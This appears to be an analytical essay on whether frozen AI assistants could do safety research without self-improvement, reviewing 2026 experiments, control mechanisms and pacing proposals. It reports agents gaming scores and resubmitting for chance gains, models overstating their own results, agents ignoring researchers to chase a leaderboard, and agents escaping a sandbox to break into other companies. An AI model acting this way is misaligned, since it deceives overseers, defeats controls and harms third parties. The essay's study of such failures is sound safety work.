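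People can also ask an assistant for designs that are easy to check, and turn down a more efficient design if they can't follow the argument for it. This wouldn't work if every safe design were too complicated for people to understand, but nobody knows whether that is true.

### If AI is worse at philosophy

People have long worried that AI will become good at technical problems long before it is good at philosophy. A safe design may depend on answers to philosophical questions, such as what it means to act on people's values when those people disagree or change their minds. An AI assistant might then speed up everything except the philosophical work that is holding the project back.

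In 2025 the philosopher Carlsmith found the best models decent at philosophy and better than most smart undergraduates. He noted that philosophy might be easier to automate than laboratory science in one respect, because it doesn't require waiting for experiments. Models' judgement in open-ended work has been less reliable. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no earlier public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered.

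This gap may well close, but people could find it hard to tell when it has. If a model writes a better philosophy paper than its reviewers could, they may not be able to tell it apart from one that is only more persuasive. An assistant that lags in philosophy would still free people from technical work, leaving them more time for the questions that only they can judge.

### How much checking slows things down

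Suppose a safe design needs 20 years of work at the human rate, and 30% of this is checking that only people can do. The checking then takes 6 years and everything else takes 14. If an assistant does everything else *s* times as fast, and the checking takes as long as before, the project takes 6 + 14/*s* years.

| Speed-up of everything except checking | Years in total | Years in total if people also check twice as fast |
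|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 17 |
| 4 times | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| 100 times | 6.1 | 3.1 |

However fast the AI is, the project takes at least 6 years unless the checking speeds up. Suppose a frozen assistant works ten times as fast as people, and a self-improving AI reaches a hundred times their speed. The self-improvement would save only about 15 months, while doubling the speed of checking would save the team with the frozen assistant 3 years.

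These numbers depend heavily on how much of the work is checking. If it is 5% instead of 30%, the frozen assistant takes 2.9 years and the self-improving AI takes 1.2, so self-improvement matters much more. The share could also grow if Bowkis and colleagues are right. If AI's research takes three times as long to check as human research, the checking alone takes 18 years, and a team with the frozen assistant needs 19.4 years, almost as long as people working alone.

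A team can cut the delay by turning questions of judgement into questions that a computer or an experiment can settle. Mathematicians have already done the slow part for the Riemann hypothesis by agreeing on its statement before there is any proof. A safety team could likewise work on definitions and tests before its AI assistant is good enough for the team to need them.

None of this slows a competitor who skips the checking. Such a competitor would finish the same 14 years of other work in 1.4 years with the tenfold assistant and in less than two months with the AI that improves itself.

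## How fast AI systems have worked on safety research so far

In 2025 and 2026 several teams gave AI agents real problems from safety research and compared the results with people's. They mostly chose problems where a program could score each attempt, so the agents rarely had to wait for human judgment. This makes the results fairly easy to interpret, but they come from the part of safety research where AI agents should do best.

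### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems come to know more than people do, people will have to train them with labels that are sometimes wrong. Researchers imitate this with two language models. The weaker one (the teacher) labels a set of examples, and the stronger one (the student) learns from those labels, mistakes included. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

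PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports an April 2026 Anthropic experiment on training a strong model with a weaker model's labels. The measure was performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the strong model does only as well as the weaker one and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the task of judging which of two chatbot replies is better, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

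This comparison is hard to turn into a speed. The people stopped at 0.23, so nobody knows whether they would have reached 0.97 with another month of work or never reached it. They were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the people's code. The agents also put in much more work, since two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in only 112 hours.

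The 0.97 figure probably also overstates the agents' performance a little. Agents could submit answers as often as they liked, and some exploited this. One trick was to change a single answer and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Another was to train many copies with different random starting points and keep whichever happened to score highest. On a mathematics task, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the teacher. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

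The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another of their methods worked only on mathematics. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, because they tried only one way of drawing out what the model already knew. That may be right, but the April experiment still has not shown a benefit for a model that people use.

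### Ten alignment failures

The August experiment is better evidence on that point. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to train out of small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent went round the following loop:

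1. It read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the new model on several safety tests and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly suffered.

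The score was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one of the tests scored zero.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long costs about $130 in model fees, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

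But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could test a method, see the score and try again. The winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison between agents and researchers.

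The methods generalised better than those from April. For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on a safety test that the agents had never seen, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did well on almost every comparison in Petri, a tool for provoking bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

The most relevant result for an AI assistant came from a smaller trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 helped to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could only write training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one, a data set of only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is impressive for two and a half days, though the score covers only the ten failures. Sonnet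 5 was also optimising against the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive long further training on other tasks.

Cheating was less of a problem than in April. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. However, the agents made little effort to hide their cheating, so this was not a difficult test of the monitor.

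### Finding a hidden goal

Somebody has to find a fault before it can be trained out. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes AI agents that do this. Researchers had trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then challenged four teams of people to discover it. Three of the teams succeeded. Under realistic conditions, a single AI agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and it tended to stick with an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

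Two other agents had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a particular kind of bad behaviour, and in 88% of runs the test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with models and found seven of the ten odd behaviours that researchers had planted in those models. A person still had to read the transcripts it flagged.

These figures are more than a year old and almost certainly understate what current models can do. The faults were also planted, which may have made them easier or harder to find than faults that arise by themselves. The agents had one advantage over the human teams, because a frozen model can attempt the puzzle a hundred times from exactly the same state, while a person who has solved it cannot attempt it again. This let Anthropic measure which tools made success more likely, and it found that tools for looking inside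 the faulty model and for searching its training data were key.

### Giving people and AI the same conditions

None of these comparisons let people and AI work on the same problem with the same equipment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came much closer, using eight open-ended research tasks and 24 expert researchers from places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It was designed to measure how well a researcher chooses experiments and learns from the results, separately from programming skill. The researcher, whether a person or a model, only described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carried it out. Each researcher had one chip, 40 hours of computing on it, and five days.

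At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert, so a score that took the expert 40 hours of computing would take the model roughly 17. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because the models were far better at some tasks than at others. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123.

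If experiments take up half of a project's time and the rest stays the same, a 2.3-fold gain from choosing them better makes the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast. But TasteVal leaves out much of what an assistant contributes, because the experts already had an AI to write and run their code. The 2.3 therefore measures what a team with an AI programmer gains by also letting AI choose its experiments. The full advantage over people working without AI should be larger.

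Some of the tasks resemble safety research, such as modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts, which is close to the jailbreak problem in the August experiment. Others were ordinary AI development, such as choosing data for pretraining. Every task had a clear score that a program could calculate quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54. With so few tasks, this could be chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores, so the result does not show that AI would do worse than people who couldn't see theirs. But it does suggest that the 2.3 figure is a poor guide to problems where nobody knows how to measure success.

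The models showed a weakness that would matter a good deal in safety research. The strongest experts first measured how much the results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A team relying on such a model could adopt a safety method whose good results were due to chance.

### Tuning a method and finding a design idea

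In all these experiments, people had already decided what to improve and how to measure it. This is clearest in the April experiment, where studying a weak teacher and a strong student and measuring the PGR were both research ideas in themselves. Bowkis and colleagues consider work on improving a given measure an early stage of automation. They expect AI to invent new lines of research, and measures for them, only at a later stage.

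The search for a safe design probably needs both tuning and new ideas. Suppose a company wants a model that does not flatter its users. An agent might tune the model's training by trying 150 recipes and choosing the one that reduces flattery most in a test. Somebody might instead think of a way to build AI that would have no reason to flatter anyone, and then work out how to tell whether it had succeeded. Yudkowsky's early argument was about finding ideas of this second kind, and the experiments provide much less evidence about them.

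The limited evidence suggests that AI has been weaker here. In the August experiment, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy were variations on a single approach already prominent in the literature. When two extra agents had to have a judge approve each method as novel, their ideas became more original, but the results improved on one problem and got worse on the other under Petri's audits.

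Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most used or combined existing methods, some changed one, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained nothing new either. Forty hours of computing on a task with a clear score may not be a setting that tends to produce new ideas.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a more direct test, though not one of safety research. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing to invent a training technique, and their results were compared with those of a recent technique from a human-written paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until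 chance produced a better score, then described their work as more successful and more original than it was. Newer models that seemed to remember the paper still could not match its result, so part of the difficulty was in carrying out a good idea. The test used only one paper, and it set a high standard, since most human attempts to invent a successful technique also fail.

Choosing between ideas is a separate skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models do this with proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The test then used 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers considered one clearly better. Claude Fable 5, the best model, picked the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers would have agreed about 77% of the time. Most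 models did little better than guessing.

A reader of *TASTE* fairly objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not. Before those discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so the results don't show that people can reliably recognise good safety research and AI can't. But if the models are near chance even on the clearest cases, a team cannot yet rely on them to choose its research direction.

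The pattern is similar outside safety. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often chose the same broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. An excellent proposal could lose marks because nobody had published it, so the score measures agreement with people as much as quality. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which AI agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas.

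People who use research agents also still make most of the research choices. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people remained pivotal, particularly in thinking of ideas. OpenAI's "research intern" handles well-defined tasks. Staff there gave agents longer and harder jobs during 2026, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that they rarely used agents for high-level planning. Staff may prefer to do the planning themselves, so this is weaker evidence about what agents can do than the tests are.

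The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude, which the Lean community certified in November 2026, is strong evidence that AI can have new ideas. A computer could check that proof, but proposals for safe AI designs seldom come with a comparable check.

### When the score gets in the way

If agents do best with a clear score, researchers could devise scores for the vaguer parts of safety research. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can improve their scores on without exploiting them. They found that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than thinking of them would have, so people would have time to design such measures.

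*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three trials at Arcadia Impact, an alignment group, that show how awkward automated safety research can be. Each trial gave four to six Claude agents a task and a leaderboard, usually for about 16 hours. In one, the agents had to write an essay, with evidence, arguing that Claude was shaping the opinions of AI safety researchers. An AI judge scored the drafts. The agents soon worked out that the judge's scores varied by chance, and began to submit the same draft repeatedly. After about 150 submissions, the essay had hardly changed. When the researchers stepped in and asked for good science, the agents mostly kept trying to raise their score.

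In the most successful trial, agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training would not remove it. The score accidentally became useless because their early attempts already got top marks. The agents created harder tests of their own, used them to improve their methods, and eventually succeeded. A second run went much the same way.

This is only one task, but the result is encouraging because devising a better test goes a small step beyond tuning, towards the kind of work that a safe design needs. However, as the hours passed, the agents began describing their work in language so odd and compressed that the researchers struggled to follow it. Asking a copy of an agent what the agent was doing helped, although the copy could lie.

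### Fixed models from an improving line

In each of these experiments, the model that did the research stayed the same. The agents kept notes and read one another's findings, which helped them with the problem they were working on, but they did not train a better version of themselves. An AI can therefore do useful safety research quickly without improving itself.

People might not have had such an AI by 2026 if nobody had ever used AI to build AI. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 probably arrived sooner because Anthropic uses its models to help build the next ones, though nobody knows how much sooner. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what a team could achieve by freezing a 2026 model, but much weaker evidence about what it could have achieved under a plan that ruled out AI help from the start.

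TasteVal also suggests how much a team loses by freezing its AI model too early. Claude Opus 4.8 chose experiments 84% as efficiently as the best experts, so a team that had stayed with it would need about 2.7 times as much experimental computing as one using Opus 5.5. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months. A team with plenty of chips and a few months to spare would therefore lose less than the efficiency trend suggests.

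Such a team could also let its frozen model think for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient but cost 53% more. The efficiency estimate ranges from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain, but their best estimate is that the extra thinking helped as much as about six weeks of progress in new models.

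## Whether an AI could be kept from improving itself

An AI assistant is an alternative to a self-improving AI only as long as it does not improve itself. It might find a way around a restriction on self-improvement, or the company that owns it might lift the restriction to keep up with a competitor. Freezing a model's weights is easier than controlling a program that people allow to improve itself up to a point, or an AI that can improve everything around its weights.

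### Stopping after 50,000 improvements

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky worked out how people might interrupt a takeoff in its early stages. Under "controlled ascent", an AI that starts improving unusually fast stops improving itself until its programmers have caught up. For a primitive program like Eurisko, he considered this a mundane programming problem. The program counts its own improvements, such as writing a new rule of thumb or successfully adjusting a setting. A programmer who has checked the program and found nothing wrong presses a button, which removes improvements made more than half an hour ago from the count.

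In his example, the program makes about 1,000 improvements on a normal day. What happens next depends on how many improvements no programmer has validated:

- At 10,000, the program sends the programmers a preliminary alert.
- At 50,000, it stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers, but keeps running.
- At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. The count can still rise after 50,000 because some of its learning is automatic.
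- At 51,050, separate emergency code shuts down a more advanced AI that should have done so itself by then.

If the programmers all took a two-week holiday, the program would make only about 14,000 improvements, which would trigger nothing worse than the alert. But if its pace doubled every day, it would reach 50,000 on the sixth day. Yudkowsky wanted the program to check the count after every improvement because he thought a program that made full use of a 2001 processor might improve a great deal in an hour.

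The counter ignores the size of each improvement. It would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very large improvements, or an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000. Yudkowsky accepted these limits because he thought the counter gave 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort, and he recommended one for every recursively self-improving program, whatever its intended purpose. The counter also depends on programmers checking the program. If someone presses the button every evening without checking, the program can make almost 50,000 improvements a day and trigger only the preliminary alert.

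Yudkowsky called the counter "only a makeshift safeguard" because it would stop working as the AI became more intelligent. An AI that rewrites its own code might delete the counter by accident, taking it for a bug. A more advanced AI would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and might try to repair it. Beyond that point, he thought, the AI would have to want to stop, because it believed that too much improvement without outside guidance might make it unFriendly. In his illustration, further growth has a value of +1,000 to the AI at first, −100 once the count passes 50,000, and −10,000 once it passes 51,000. An AI with this belief might point out improvements that its programmers had overlooked.

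So the simple version works only on simple programs, and the lasting version requires part of a solution to alignment. Yudkowsky thought this part was fairly small, because an AI could accept a request to slow down without fully understanding why. But he doubted that any sensible set of goals could justify a permanent delay. He intended controlled ascent to give the programmers time to catch up, not to keep an AI at the same level for good.

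In one respect, a frozen language model is easier to keep from improving itself. It can't change its weights just by thinking, whereas Eurisko could rewrite its own rules. It would need access to the weights and to a lot of chips, and people can restrict both without relying on the model to cooperate.

### A fixed number of rounds

Karnofsky thought people could let an AI improve itself up to a limit. In a 2012 passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he suggested connecting a tool AI to a self-improvement process that ends after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and produces a new tool. He was answering the claim that a self-improving AI must become an agent, and he did not explain how the process would work.

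The Darwin Gödel Machine later did something like this on a small scale, stopping after 80 rounds and leaving a fixed agent. Each rewrite adds to the risk of damage to the AI's goals, so a cap on rewrites also limits that risk.

However, it is hard to choose the number of rounds, because nobody would know in advance how much each one would improve the AI. Ten rounds would make it about 1.6 times as capable if each round made it 5% more capable, but about 58 times as capable if each made it 50% more capable. Stopping at a set level of intelligence avoids this problem in theory, but people would need a test that the AI could not fail on purpose, and a single round might take the AI well past that level.

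It would be safer to run one round of self-improvement at a time and examine the result before starting another. One reader of Karnofsky's proposal imagined a tool that only prints the changes it would make to its own code, so that people can decide whether to make them. AI companies already work in something like rounds, each ending with a new model, but none has said how many rounds there will be.

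### Building a calculator

Arbital's entry on KANSI describes how an AI that cannot change its own code might get around that restriction. People can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic faster, so they built calculators from materials around them. The AI might likewise build tools outside itself if it thought very differently from how it would prefer to think. Constant supervision would catch most such cases, according to the entry, but some might slip through. People might therefore need an AI that accepts its makers' restrictions willingly, and they would still have to study what keeps an AI's way of thinking stable, even if they never let it rewrite itself.

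The AI agents of 2026 often build calculators, such as short programs that add up a column of figures, and this is nearly always harmless. An agent that keeps notes can remember things that its frozen weights do not contain. Training a second model to choose its experiments takes an agent much further toward self-improvement. If it trains a better version of itself, it is no longer an assistant, even though its own weights have not changed.

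A rule that cleanly separates these cases would be hard to write, but a team can control how many chips the agent gets, whether it can reach the internet, and whether it keeps its notes from one task to the next. Each of these limits can hinder the research. Anthropic's agents, for example, needed chips to test their safety methods and learned from one another's findings. A team could still give its agents enough chips to train small models but far too few to train a successor.

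Such limits have already failed at least once. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The agents were not trying to improve themselves, but an AI that can break into other companies' computers could also use those computers to improve itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training.

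### When a competitor does not hold back

A developer could also decide to remove a perfectly reliable restriction. In two essays from 2025, Carlsmith describes the pressure to do so. He compares a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built so far, with its "safety range", which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. A developer working alone can do this by waiting whenever the frontier gets too close to the edge of the range. But Carlsmith points out that if there are several developers, each may take greater risks because it worries that another will gain power or market share.

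AI labour can raise either the frontier of AI capability or the level of capability that is safe. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes these as two feedback loops. More capable AI can speed up work on capability, and safe AI can help make the next AI safe. For people to stay in control, the safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or help restrain it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on how a company divides its AI labour. Suppose its best model is 20 points below the safe limit. Without AI labour, capability would rise by 10 points a year and the safe limit by 6. AI labour adds another 10 points a year, which the company can divide between capability and the safe limit.

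| Share of AI labour spent on safety | Rise in capability per year | Rise in safe limit per year | Time until capability passes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 7 | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 15 | 11 | 5 years |
| 70% | 13 | 13 | Never |

Without any AI labour, capability would also pass the limit after five years. So in this example, AI labour helps only if the company uses more than half of it for safety.

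The leading companies have long had most of their human researchers working on capability, and they would plausibly use AI researchers the same way. A company that says it must advance now to stay competitive will probably still have competitors when its AI can do safety research. Assigning a small share of the AI researchers to safety might be enough if safety needs much less work than capability, or if a shortage of chips slows capability research more than safety research. But relying on either would be a large risk.

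Carlsmith thinks that if developers can pause only for a limited time, they might do best to wait until AI reaches what he calls a "sweet spot", where it can make an enormous difference to safety but can't yet take control from people, given their precautions. Pausing there would let AI do a great deal of safety research. He is not sure that such a stage exists, or that it would last long enough for developers to benefit. He also acknowledges that a plan to advance quickly and stop just before AI becomes too dangerous deserves scepticism.

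If developers stop making AI more capable, the AI doing safety research also stops improving, so the safety loop partly stalls. A team with a strict assistant faces this problem, which is a good reason to freeze a strong model rather than a weak one.

In 2012, Karnofsky responded to people who argued that someone would build an agent simply to beat the other teams. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to do that was unlikely to use a theory of Friendliness. He thought the world needed security measures to prevent people from launching unsafe AI more than it needed the theory. The same objection applies to using an assistant to find safe designs, because a careless team could ignore the design a careful team found.

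One reader thought that no such measures could work, and compared a promise not to build agents with a promise not to build the atomic bomb. Another replied that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread extreme fallout, but added that bombs need huge facilities while an AI agent would need only the right information. That difference has turned out to be smaller than it seemed, since the leading models of 2026 need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that a self-improving AI could benefit its owner far more than a cobalt bomb could.

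### The proposals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures that day, all from staff at companies building frontier models. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026), including those of Jakub Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter asks for mechanisms that people could use later, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

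In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. That month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow capability growth so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law for frontier AI companies with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of frontier AI generally. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from using AI to write code that filters data, which companies have done for years, to "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention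 or understanding. He does not think AI can do the latter yet, but it may be able to soon, and he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

His speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to make future frontier models more capable. He opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

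Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait on its own, as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that safety and security work can continue during the wait. For those two weeks, the newest model is close to being an assistant in the strict sense, although Anthropic can still use older models for capability research. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company is also moving more than 100 staff to safety.

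### How much a wait would slow things down

At the pace of 2026, a 14-day wait makes little difference. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments doubled about every three months. If that continued, a company whose models were always 14 days out of date would be about 10% less efficient on this measure. A 60-day wait would make it 37% less efficient, and a 90-day wait about 50%. The effect on research as a whole would be smaller, because choosing experiments is only part of the work.

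A waiting period would matter more if AI did all the research and each model depended on the one before. Each model would then have to finish its wait before starting work on its successor, so there could be at most four generations a year with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and 26 with a 14-day wait. But, like Yudkowsky's counter, a waiting period does not limit the size of each improvement.

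In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) made a similar calculation and was nearly speechless at the result. Häggström assumed that people would lose control after six more generations of Claude and that no progress would take place during the waits, so 14 days per generation would delay the catastrophe by 84 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems whatever its competitors do, and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will follow.

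The longer wait would add 360 to 540 days over six generations. This would help a good deal, but it could let Chinese companies catch up. In Parekh's summary of the essay, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Six waits of 60 days would use up even a twelve-month lead, unless Chinese companies waited too.

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, draws the opposite conclusion from Amodei. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up the safety research. America's lead is much shorter than that, so such a long slowdown would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the offer was serious. If China still seemed determined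 to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

Both positions depend heavily on how much work a safe design still needs. If a frozen model could finish that work in a few months, a series of 90-day waits might be enough. If the work would take years, only an agreement that includes China would allow enough time.

### Writing and enforcing a rule

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained on 18 November that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. Amodei's essay answered part of this 12 days later, but somebody still has to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable, and when a company is using a model to improve the next one. For example, a new model checking the company's code for security holes might find a bug that makes training 20% slower. Fixing it would speed up work on the next model, though nobody had asked for capability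 research.

An outright ban would need an even clearer definition. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, a November 2026 article in the magazine *Reason*, reports that Representative Greg Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be narrower than the one on superintelligence that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed in September. If a ban on recursive self-improvement covered any use of AI to build better AI, every leading AI company would already be violating it, but if it covered only AI that builds its successor without people, a company might comply by keeping an engineer involved.

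Limits also face political resistance. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for limits on the same day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies shape the rules to suit themselves. That is a fair worry about rules drafted by an AI company, but a waiting period would hurt the company with the best model most. The plan would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

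In September, Trump and Congress were in no hurry to regulate AI, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026), which may improve the chances of a law.

California may act first. On 8 December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. From April 2027, it would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can spend on frontier AI research and development. It would also impose a wait like Amodei's, starting when a developer last changes a model's weights. During the wait, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. The bill leaves the length of the wait and the computing limit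 blank.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its sponsors. They think it might gain about a year, though they call that quite optimistic. They worry most that the bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations. Algorithms have improved so much that a new model just under this threshold might be better at research than a larger one from several months earlier, so a company could do its AI research with small new models and hardly slow down. A start-up could also do the research with a big developer's newest model, and the results might reach that developer. Independent checks on how developers report their use of computing power would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limits take effect.

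Because a new waiting period starts only when a model's weights change, a company could give an older model better tools and notes without having to wait again. The resulting agent might be much better at research.
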